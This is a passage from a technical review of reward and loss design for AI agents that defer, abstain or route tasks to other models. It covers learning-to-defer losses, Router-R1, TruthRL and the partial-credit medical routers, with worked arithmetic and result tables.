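Retraining a large model to defer is often impractical. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a two-stage alternative in which developers first train the model, then fix it and train only a router, the function that decides when to defer. The router chooses between the fixed model and the receivers, and the loss on each case is the penalty assigned to the option it picks. The model cannot adapt to its receivers, but developers can add or replace a router without changing the model.

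The earlier two-stage losses were realizable-consistent only when each receiver's cost was constant. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the guarantee to costs based on actual errors. With more than two options, their proof assumes that at most one is right on any case, which is rarely true when the receivers are capable. On four image datasets, their loss raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points over the earlier one.

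Systems trained in a single stage without a fee for deferring show why the fee matters. On photographs of house numbers, a system trained with an earlier loss was 95.8% accurate and deferred 21% of cases, while one trained with the new loss was 96.1% accurate and deferred 73%. Without a fee, the two systems score almost equally well on the deferral loss, even though the second defers more than three times as often.

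### Choosing what to tell the receiver

A hand-off can also include information, such as search results or a customer's payment records. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of what information to send to the deferral loss. The system picks a receiver and an information source before it sees the information, and the loss includes a penalty for each. For every receiver, the best rule finds the source, or the option of sending nothing extra, with the lowest expected total of errors and penalties. It then picks the receiver with the lowest total.

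The best receiver can therefore depend on what information is available to buy. Suppose receiver A errs on 30% of cases unaided and on 10% with a document that costs 0.05, while receiver B errs on 20% either way, and neither charges a fee. B is better without the document, but A is better with it, because A's error rate plus the document's cost is 0.15, compared with 0.20 for B.

Multiplying a loss for the choice of receiver by a loss for the choice of source can lead to the wrong decision. In one of Montreuil and colleagues' examples, the first receiver has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first receiver without extra information. Under one version of the product loss, each receiver's score is twice the square root of the product of its two penalties, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40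 for the second. The system then picks the second receiver, because the first one's score includes the 0.90 penalty for an option the system would never have used.

Their own method estimates the error of each combination of receiver and source, then adds the fees. They tested it on checking factual claims, where the sources were retrieved passages, and on detecting fraud, where the sources were customer details. Its average loss, including fees, was 0.576 on the claims, compared with 0.584 for a standard surrogate, and 0.253 on fraud, compared with 0.258. Each comparison was at one level of fees. The gains are small, and the researchers measured them on the same development data they used to choose settings.

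### Exact credit requires complete records

The strongest argument for the deferral loss is that it rewards a hand-off exactly as much as it helps. Deferring a case instead of answering it changes the expected score by q − c − p, so deferring to a receiver that is no better than the agent lowers the score. The agent cannot earn a bonus by handing off easy cases, and the designer has only one number to set, the penalty for deferring.

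The main objection is that, to compute the surrogate, the trainer must know whether the receiver would have been right on every training case, including those the agent will end up keeping. Mozannar and colleagues note that each case needs both a true label and the receiver's own answer. In their X-ray example, the true label might come from the consensus of three or more radiologists and the receiver's answer from another who took no part in it, so each training case takes at least four readings. For an agent that does long coding tasks, the receiver would have to do every task as well to provide a complete record.

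Standard training asks every receiver about every case, so 10,000 training cases and five receivers require 50,000 answers. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) point out that this defeats the purpose of deferral, which is to use costly experts sparingly. Their method asks at most one receiver about each case. It picks a receiver at random, then decides whether to ask based on how much the routers that still fit the data disagree about that receiver. If they nearly agree, another answer would add little information. The method weights each collected answer by 1 divided by the probability of collecting it, so answers that were less likely to be collected count for more.

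On ten datasets, DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of standard training with about 35–40% of the answers when there were two labels, and less than 30% when there were more. Part of this saving is automatic because each dataset had one receiver per label, and asking at most one of them halves the number of answers with two labels and cuts it to a twenty-sixth with 26. The receivers were also artificial, each always right about one label and guessing on the rest. Real receivers' skills are less clear-cut, and learning them may take more answers.

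Montreuil and colleagues use similar weights when a training record contains only some of the information a receiver could have had. If the trainer obtains one of four sources at random for each case, each result counts four times. The resulting estimate is right on average but noisy, so their method also uses one receiver's answers without extra information, which are available for every case. Suppose another option errs on 10% of cases when this reference receiver is right and on 60% when the reference is wrong. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The trainer can estimate the reference's error rate from all the records, and needs the extra information only to estimate the 10% and 60% rates.

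Under a fixed budget, this favors incomplete records on many cases over complete records on fewer. With 8,000 purchases on the fraud task, the average loss was 0.256 for incomplete records and 0.263 for complete ones. Incomplete records also did better at all nine budgets on the fact-checking task.

Weights can correct for rare observations but not for absent ones. This is a problem for an agent that learns after release, because it normally sees the receiver's answer only on cases it has handed off. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model in this position, whose deferral rule learns from human feedback that arrives late and only on deferred cases. If such a system never defers a certain kind of question, it gets no evidence of how well the receiver would answer it. The agent therefore needs to hand off some cases it would otherwise keep.

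Other methods estimate the missing answers. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, build a profile of each expert from a few answers and use it to generate artificial answers for the remaining cases. On three datasets, a system trained on these performed nearly as well as one with complete information. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method by Nguyen and colleagues that alternates between estimating the missing answers and refitting the model to them. The paper's own deferral method needs no training. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling the decisions of many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Estimation reduces the number of expert answers needed for training, but any error in the estimates becomes an error in the credit. If a receiver's profile overstates its skill on some kind of case,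 the agent learns to hand off cases it should have kept.

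## Rewarding success and charging for help in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not need complete records because it uses only the results of what the agent tried. Each attempt at a task earns a reward that depends on the final answer and the cost of any help. This makes the method practical for agents that call other language models.

### Adding a cost term to correctness

The simplest design adds up two scores, one for being right and one for being cheap. Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, trained a small language model to answer questions with the help of six larger ones. Output in the wrong format earns −1. Otherwise the reward is:

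reward = (1 − α) × correctness + α × cheapness

Correctness is either 1 or 0. Cheapness ranges from 0 for the most expensive calls to 1 for the cheapest, and α sets how much cheapness matters. A call's cost is the number of tokens (roughly words) in the receiver's answer times the receiver's price per token. To calculate cheapness, the method scales the square root of this cost using the last 1,000 costs, excluding the extremes.

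The agent earns the cheapness score even when its answer is wrong. With α = 0.6, the cheapest wrong answer earns 0.6 and the most expensive right answer earns 0.4. A better but more expensive receiver is worth calling only if it raises the chance of success by more than the loss in cheapness times α / (1 − α). If the call lowers cheapness by 0.2, it has to raise the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points at α = 0.6, 47 points at 0.7 and 80 points at 0.8. At 0.9 it would have to raise it by more than 180 points, which is impossible.

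The main experiment set α to 0, so asking for help did not reduce the reward. The best version answered an average of 41.6% of questions correctly across seven sets of factual questions. The same small model scored 13.5% alone and 33.8% when it always consulted the largest model in the pool. Zhang and colleagues then raised α and tested the router on four of the sets. The table gives averages over those four, with costs in the paper's own units.

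| System | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Router-R1, α = 0 | 39.0% | 134.6 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.6 | 38.9% | 116.0 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.7 | 27.2% | 27.0 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.8 | 25.8% | 25.9 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.9 | 22.9% | 5.7 |
| Always consult the largest model | 30.1% | 19.5 |

At α = 0.6, the router cut costs by 14% with almost no loss of accuracy. Between 0.6 and 0.7, cost fell by about three quarters and accuracy by almost 12 points. The moving scale may have sharpened this drop. As the router shifts to cheaper calls, the range of recent costs narrows, so the same difference in price covers more of the scale and pushes the router further towards cheap calls. At 0.7 and 0.8, the trained router was less accurate and more expensive than always consulting the largest model.

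The cost term did teach the router the sensible habit of trying a small model first and a larger one if that failed. For a question about where the father of the Inca ruler Topa Inca Yupanqui died, the router first called an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which replied that it didn't know. It then called the 70-billion-parameter version, which correctly answered Cusco.

### Charging only when the task succeeds

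Qian and colleagues multiply instead of adding, which is how their reward gives failures nothing:

reward = success × (K − λ × cost)

Success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus, and λ sets the strength of the charge. Dividing the reward by K gives 1 − c for a successful hand-off, where c is λ × cost / K. The bonus must exceed the largest possible charge, because an expensive success would otherwise earn less than a failure.

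The router, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on reasoning problems of varied difficulty, mixed with small talk and simple factual questions so that it would also meet requests it could safely answer alone. The list of receivers and their prices changed during training to stop the router from memorizing which receivers to favor.

Training greatly improved this model as a router. Untrained, it scored 57% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and 19% on the 2024 AIME problems. After training with λ = 2, it scored 83% and 74%, at a lower cost on both. GPT-5 in the same role scored 84% on OlympiadBench at about nine times the trained router's cost. But GPT-5-nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model, did nearly as well as the trained router without router training. It cost about half to two thirds as much on all eight benchmarks in this comparison. Its accuracy was within three points of the trained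 router's on six of them and five or six points lower on the other two.

Qian and colleagues trained three routers, each with a different value of λ. Each cell in the table shows accuracy and average cost per question in US cents. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, while Codeforces and LiveCodeBench contain programming problems.

| Benchmark | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
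| MATH-500 | 93%, 0.33 | 94%, 0.22 | 91%, 0.29 |
| AIME 2024 | 81%, 0.91 | 74%, 0.68 | 78%, 1.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 77%, 1.05 | 77%, 1.54 | 50%, 0.86 |
| Codeforces | 50%, 1.29 | 52%, 1.11 | 51%, 1.30 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71%, 0.49 | 72%, 0.45 | 61%, 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63%, 0.78 | 68%, 0.72 | 42%, 0.64 |

A higher charge did not reliably lower cost. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increased spending on AIME 2025 by almost half and left accuracy unchanged. On six of the eight benchmarks in the comparison with GPT-5-nano, the router with λ = 3 spent more than the one with λ = 2. Qian and colleagues suggest that a very strict charge hurts accuracy, and that training then restores it in ways that affect cost unpredictably. Each setting had only one router, so chance differences between training runs could also explain much of the pattern. The strictest charge had its clearest effect on GPQA Diamond, where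 it cut cost by 71% and accuracy by 11 points.

Su and colleagues also give failed attempts no reward, but they calculate the reward for a success from several measurements. For each attempt, they record whether it solved the task, what it cost, how long it took and how often it called each tool. They rescale each measurement from 0 to 1 across all attempts at the same task, so that the most expensive attempt gets 0 for cost and the cheapest gets 1. They then multiply each number by a weight that represents the user's preferences and add the results.

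Suppose a user puts a weight of 1 on correctness, 0.5 on cost and 0 on everything else. A successful attempt earns 1.5 if it is the cheapest of eight and 1 if it is the most expensive. Any failure earns 0. Cost is scaled within the group, so these rewards are the same whether the cheapest and most expensive attempts cost 10 and 11 cents or 10 and 90 cents. The agent therefore learns to prefer cheaper attempts, but the reward it loses for each extra cent varies from group to group.

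A user who wants searches to stay on a local machine for privacy can put a high weight on the local search tool. The successful attempt that calls this tool most often then earns the most for that part of the reward. This respects the user's preference but can also reward more calls than the task needs.

Su and colleagues used this reward to train Orchestrator-8B from the small model Qwen3-8B. They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, which tests whether an agent calls software functions correctly. The costs and times in the table are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

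| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with other models to call | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

These results date from 2025, and the strongest models now score far higher on Humanity's Last Exam. Su and colleagues used only the exam questions that have no images.

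Access to stronger models raised Qwen3-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam by about 26 points before training, and training added another 6.5. Training had a larger effect on cost, which it cut by two thirds. The trained model called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps on τ²-Bench and used cheaper models or tools for the rest. It also followed users' stated preferences about tools better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 did.

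### Charging only for avoidable help

Penalizing every call also penalizes help that the agent needed. Gul and colleagues avoid this by comparing each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. They find the fewest searches used in any correct attempt, and reduce the reward for other correct attempts only for searches beyond that number. If that number is one, the first search carries no penalty, and if it is zero, every search counts as avoidable.

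They tried three discounts. The table shows what a correct answer earns when another attempt at the same question was correct without any search.

| Discount | After one search | After two searches |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Halving for each extra search | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Strict | 0 | 0 |

The discount's severity mattered most on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that usually need only one fact. With the mild discount, the model searched on 99.8% of the questions and got 59.8% right. With the strict one, it answered 36.4% of them from memory, and its overall accuracy was 56.4%. Per hundred questions, the strict discount led to about 36 fewer searches and between three and four fewer correct answers than the mild one. The strict discount is therefore better only if a correct answer is worth less than about ten searches.

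The next table compares the strict version with a model that had no search tool and one that could search without a penalty. All three started from Qwen2.5-3B. Questions in HotPotQA and 2Wiki require the model to combine several facts.

| Question set | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, free search | Accuracy, strict discount | Searches per question, free | Searches per question, strict | Answered without search, strict |
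|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26.0% | 57.3% | 56.4% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 36.4% |
| HotPotQA | 26.5% | 56.3% | 53.3% | 3.00 | 1.10 | 28.9% |
| 2Wiki | 9.2% | 45.4% | 46.2% | 2.98 | 1.64 | 14.3% |

The model also chose fairly well which questions to answer from memory. On Natural Questions, it got 57.4% of these right, and 55.8% of those it searched for once. A model that answered every question from memory got only 26.0% right, so the questions the first model chose to answer from memory were much easier for it than average.

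A discount for avoidable help has no effect if the agent never tries to do without it. When the agent searches once in every attempt in a group, all the correct attempts earn full reward, and nothing encourages it to search less. Gul and colleagues therefore first trained the model on 1,000 examples in which they had randomly set the number of searches, from zero to two. About 35% of the answers in these examples were wrong, but this did little harm because the examples were meant only to vary how often the model searched. Without this step, some runs with harsher discounts produced a model that never searched.

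*SlimSearcher* (2026) uses a similar reward for agents that research questions on the web. Wrong answers earn nothing. For each correct attempt, it adds up tool use, with different weights for different tools, and the reward falls exponentially with the excess over the lowest total among the correct attempts. The paper argues that a fixed penalty per call often gives training too weak a signal and biases agents towards short attempts.

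### When the type of charge changes the decision

An additive charge applies whether or not the task succeeds, while a success-gated charge applies only if it succeeds. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, the charge is c, and the receiver succeeds with probability q. The average reward for a hand-off is then q − c under an additive charge and q × (1 − c) under a gated one. The difference is c × (1 − q), so it grows as the receiver becomes more likely to fail.

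| Task | Attempt alone | Hand off, additive charge of 0.2 | Hand off, gated charge of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: p = 0.4, q = 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Very hard: p = 0.05, q = 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.08 |

On the very hard task, the agent earns more by attempting the task under the additive charge and by handing it off under the gated charge. If the help actually costs a fifth of what a correct answer is worth, the additive charge rewards the better choice. Over a hundred such tasks, handing off would produce five more correct answers, but the help would cost as much as twenty correct answers are worth. The gated charge leaves out most of this cost because help is free whenever the task fails, while model providers bill for failed calls too. It also sets almost no limit on spending when success is unlikely. An agent that spends 0.9 of the value of a correct answer on help, for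 a 5% chance of success, still earns 0.005 on average, more than it would earn by giving up.

The case for gating concerns early training, when an agent is still learning to use a receiver, writes poor requests and often fails. Under an additive charge, a failed hand-off earns the agent less than a failed attempt of its own, so it may stop calling the receiver before it learns to do so well. Qian and colleagues chose the gate partly to avoid discouraging the router from trying expensive models on difficult problems. The gate also removes any reward for failing cheaply, such as the one Router-R1's cheapness score provides.

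Neither type guarantees an adequate answer. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) give an example in which a penalty is added to cost. A task requires a quality of 0.950. One model reaches it for $0.015, and another reaches 0.949 for $0.0006. With a penalty of $2 per unit of missing quality, the cheaper model's total is $0.0026, so the router picks the inadequate model. They recommend a fixed rule instead of a penalty wherever the quality requirement is mandatory.

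In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) compared the two types of charge. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions and carry out other tasks in 22 languages, with a much larger model available as a translator. When there was no charge for translation, the trained model called the translator twice on nearly every input, even in languages it understood well. They then tried a flat charge for every call and two charges that applied only to correct answers, one of which was the mild discount that Gul and colleagues also tested.

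All three charges made the model translate too little. In a middle group of languages with little text online, the model scored 48.7% on general questions with the flat charge and 50.2% with the mild discount, compared with 74.5% for a version with a more selective charge. On mathematics in the same languages, the scores were 51.5%, 42.2% and 61.2%, respectively. Making the charge larger or smaller didn't help, because every setting led to the same low use of the translator. In well-resourced languages, where translation was mostly unnecessary, the simpler charges scored only one or two points higher than the selective one.

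Jayarao and colleagues trace the problem to lucky guesses. A model that barely understands a question occasionally gets it right without translating. A discount for avoidable help then treats translation as avoidable and penalizes the correct attempts that used it. As the model translates less, it makes more lucky guesses, which lead to further penalties for translating.

The selective charge applies only when at least K of the attempts without translation are correct. In a group with eight such attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, at least one will be correct about 34% of the time, but four or more will be correct only about 0.04% of the time. If each attempt has an 80% chance, four or more will be correct 99% of the time. Requiring four successes therefore almost removes the charge in languages the model doesn't understand, while keeping it in those it does. The resulting model scored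 as well as the one with free translation, at 66% of the cost.

In this experiment, whether the charge was additive or gated mattered less than whether it depended on reliable evidence that the model could manage alone. However, the comparison covers only one small model and one very helpful tool, a translator. A translator rarely makes an answer worse, so the experiment doesn't test the very hard tasks on which a gated charge encourages wasteful hand-offs.

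### From simple routing to planned orchestration

Qian and colleagues hoped that their reward would also produce more elaborate strategies, such as switching models after a disappointing intermediate result or having several models refine an answer in turn. Instead, they report that training kept producing "disappointingly simple patterns", in which the router analyzed the request, picked a model and formatted the reply. They attribute this to a lack of exploration. Once a simple strategy works reasonably well, the router rarely tries the long sequences of actions that might work better. To control cost and delay, they had also switched off simultaneous and cascaded calls, which limited the router's opportunities to discover such strategies. They recommend showing a model examples of elaborate strategies before reinforcement learning begins.

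Newer systems do coordinate receivers in more elaborate ways, but their designers built much of this behavior in. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained ParaManager, a model with 4 billion parameters that splits a problem into parts, sends up to four requests at once and can ask another model to review the results. They first trained it to imitate 4,470 successful examples, favoring ones that recovered from a failed call. Without this step, reinforcement learning led the model to answer alone. Its reward is a simple sum:

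reward = correctness + format + diversity + efficiency

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Efficiency stays at 1 until an attempt exceeds a set budget and falls to 0 at twice the budget, so the agent can use some help without penalty. Diversity gives half a point for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round and another half for using at least three different tools. The agent earns these diversity points for handing off work whether or not it helps. A correct answer that the agent gives alone, in the right format and within budget, earns 3 points, the same as a wrong answer after varied, parallel calls within budget.

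ParaManager still did well, averaging 70.5% over eight benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for Su and colleagues' orchestrator when both had the same tools and models to call. Imitation alone reached 63.4%, so reinforcement learning added about seven points. A version that could make only one call at a time scored 66.5%, which suggests that parallel calls account for much of the advantage. The trained model divided its calls almost equally among three receivers, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as good use of the models' different strengths. But random choice would also produce an even split, so the split doesn't show that each task went to the model best suited to it.

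*E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further in adapting the plan as the work proceeds. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the steps towards it, assigns each step to another model and uses the results to choose the next goal. The researchers built this cycle into the system and used reinforcement learning to improve the decisions within it. During training, the system returns to a decision, tries an alternative and replays the rest of the task to compare the results and costs of each option from the same starting point.

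The reward has separate parts for success, cost and whether the plan can be carried out. The cost part is additive, so it counts even when the task fails. The method rescales each part before adding them so that none dominates. The success part measures how strong the evidence is that a decision does better than one that always fails. It is 0.92 if two of four replays succeed and 0.996 if all four do, so the orchestrator gets much more credit for making success possible than for making it reliable. On seven benchmarks, the system scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the strongest alternative.

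Both systems suggest that trained orchestrators can do more than pick one model per request. They don't contradict Qian and colleagues' observation that rewarding cheap success was not enough to produce such behavior, because both start from a workflow that already includes it. *AgentOrch* (2026) further supports the advice to begin with examples. Training on examples of complete workflows improved all five models tested, while reinforcement learning afterwards helped only some of them. It did not further improve workflow quality for Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B.

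Strong models may need less of this training. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators without training them for the role. GPT-5.4 did best on six of eight tasks, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, was clearly weaker at delegating and at combining results. Little is known about how the leading companies train their own orchestrators. According to Zhang's survey of work up to May 2026, the orchestrator in Moonshot AI's Kimi Agent Swarm is publicly known to have been trained with reinforcement learning, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their coding agents divide up work but not whether they train them to do it. Zhang also found no surveyed method that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

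## Paying for the hand-off itself

An agent can learn from the joint result only if it sometimes hands a task off. If it does so in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts at the same task has about a 15% chance of including a hand-off. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is below 2%. Gul et al. and Yuan et al. avoided this problem by first training on examples. Other designers give the hand-off its own reward.

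The few hand-offs that occur may also fail because the agent still writes poor requests. If the receiver succeeds 30% of the time with such requests and the agent succeeds 40% of the time alone, the agent expects a reward of 0.3 from handing off and 0.4 from working alone. Adding 0.2 for every hand-off raises the first figure to 0.5, so the agent keeps practicing hand-offs.

A reward for the hand-off can also stand in for a result the trainer cannot see, for example because a person will take days to reply. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies models that can stop partway through their reasoning. It assigns a fixed reward of up to 1 for stopping, to represent the value of whatever happens next, such as a refusal or a deferral.

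### The threshold that a payment sets

The arithmetic is simplest for abstention, which has no receiver. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer earns w, which is less than a. An agent with probability p of being right earns p + (1 − p) × w on average by answering. This is more than a when

p > (a − w) / (1 − w)

If an operator passes every abstention to a receiver, this threshold is also the agent's threshold for handing off. When a wrong answer earns 0, the threshold is a. Setting a to 1 − c then gives Chow's rule for classifiers that reject doubtful inputs.

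*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above a threshold of (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same threshold, because adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice is best.

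Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer and giving 0 for an abstention, where t is the confidence the grader wants. The threshold is then t / (1 − t) divided by 1 / (1 − t), which equals t.

| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half a point for abstaining | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
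| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a deduction of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that graders state the confidence threshold t in the instructions, and calls this an explicit confidence target. Some exams, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT, have similarly deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so. Without a stated threshold, no single model can be best for everyone, because some users need a more cautious model than others.

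A stated target is also convenient for hand-offs because the operator can adjust it to suit the receiver. If the receiver succeeds 90% of the time and asking for help carries a penalty of 0.2, the operator can set the target t to 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2). The operator can lower t when the only available receiver is weaker or carries a higher penalty.

### TruthRL's experiments

Wei and colleagues trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives Llama 3.1-8B's averages across all four sets when it could read retrieved documents.

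| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model had always failed | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 for right and −1 for anything else | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1, 0 and −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward almost never abstained, as one would expect from the argument of Kalai and colleagues. The model trained with the three-valued reward gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. If the two models knew about the same things, the right-or-wrong model correctly answered about 21% of the questions that only the three-valued model declined. This is well below the 50% threshold, so abstaining on them was usually correct. On a set of very hard CRAG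 questions, which almost no method could answer, the three-valued model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the right-or-wrong model was wrong on nearly all of them.

GRPO suits this reward well. An abstention earns 0, and the group's average is above 0 only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. Training therefore discourages abstaining on questions the model usually gets right when it tries, and encourages it on the rest. In effect, training uses each group to estimate roughly whether p is above the threshold of 0.5.

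Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. These are the results on CRAG, with the threshold the formula gives for each reward.

| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a payment of 0 is best because it gives the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score uses the same weights as the reward with a payment of 0. If the score also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a payment of +0.5 would score highest, by more than two points. So the best payment depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user.

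The reward for abstaining may give less precise control than the table suggests. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports separate training runs with five values of this reward between −1 and 0. At −1, abstaining earned the same as a wrong answer, and the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, where the formula gives a threshold of only 0.05, they answered far fewer questions, and raising the reward further made little difference. *KARL* (2026) points to a likely cause. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining gains an advantage whenever its reward is above that for a wrong answer, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes a gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1. *KARL* also found that fixed three-valued rewards can lead to collapse. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large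 Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining gave effective control across several models and datasets.

A reward for abstaining that depends on the question doesn't necessarily move the threshold either. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes TruthRL for using a threshold of 0.5 however hard the question is. *TIAR* sets the reward for abstaining at 1 if all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. If the model answers correctly with probability p, answering is worth 2p − 1 on average and abstaining 1 − 2p, so the two are still equal at p = 0.5. The varying reward widens the gap between the better and worse choice without changing which is better.

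The reward also depends on a grader that recognizes right answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with simple rules, the model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. A strict rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording, so the model is less likely to earn the point than to be right.

### One model for many thresholds

TruthRL trains one threshold into each model. An operator with several receivers would prefer a model that follows whatever target the prompt gives. An early attempt in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the target during training and used the deduction of t / (1 − t), but the number of wrong answers stayed about the same across targets.

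He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to GRPO. In a group where half the responses are wrong answers and half are abstentions, a wrong answer earns −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which is 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so every abstention has an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1 in both. The size of the deduction affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, which He and colleagues found were rare and became rarer during training.

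To fix this, they subtract the group's average but skip the division. The abstentions in the example then have an advantage of 0.5 at the lower target and 4.5 at the higher one. Without the division, however, a few groups with high targets can dominate training, because the deduction grows without limit as t approaches 1. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the threshold at t, and raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer at t = 0.9 earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. The model can learn from large differences between targets early on, and training is more stable later.

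They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and general knowledge questions with targets from 0 to 0.9. On eight benchmarks, raising the stated target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target made hardly any difference with TruthRL and the earlier method. The new model clearly follows the target, but not exactly, since about one answer in five was still wrong at a target of 0.9. An operator who sets t equal to q − c would therefore find that the model defers somewhat too rarely when t is high.

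### Partial credit when the agent defers

*Learning When to Collaborate* (Hou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to an actual hand-off. Its system answers questions about medical images such as X-rays and pathology slides. A small model, acting as the router, gives a first answer and marks it as certain or uncertain. The system keeps the answer if it is certain; otherwise the router recruits up to three specialist agents, and a moderator reads their reports and decides. All the agents run on the same small model and differ only in their roles.

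Apart from points for format and good reasoning, the reward is:

| Router's first answer | Marked certain | Marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | α |
| Wrong | −β | 0 |

Here α is between 0 and 1, and β is above 0. The partial credit α gives the router a reason to work out a good first answer even when it expects to defer. Marking an answer certain earns p − (1 − p) × β on average, and marking it uncertain earns p × α. The router should therefore act alone when

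p ≥ β / (1 − α + β)

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the threshold is two thirds. Without partial credit, it would be one half, as in TruthRL. A larger credit or a larger penalty makes the router defer more.

Training made the router much better at flagging its own mistakes. Errors it marked certain fell from 28.8% of all cases to 8.6%, while errors it marked uncertain rose from 5.3% to 15.7%. After training, about 79% of the first answers it marked uncertain were wrong, compared with about 11% of those it marked certain.

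Better deferral raised final accuracy much less. The next table compares three ways of using the same trained model.

| Policy | Multiple-choice questions | Free-form questions | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer alone | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.0 |
| Always consult specialists | 77.5% | 66.8% | 4.0 |
| Let the router choose | 78.1% | 68.5% | 1.2 |

The router beat both fixed policies and used far fewer calls than constant consultation. But accuracy rose by only two or three points, when it would have risen by roughly 16 if specialists had corrected every error the router flagged. Specialists that share the router's model probably share many of its mistakes. The router could not have learned this from the reward, because α depends on whether the router's own first answer was right and doesn't include the specialists' success rate.

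Hou and colleagues also report that choosing at random between acting alone and consulting scored only 65.0% on multiple-choice questions. This is weak evidence that the trained router chooses well. The random version consulted specialists about half the time, far more often than the trained router, and a random mix of policies that score 76.2% and 77.5% should score about 77%. Something besides how they chose probably differed between the two systems.

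### Paying for useful questions

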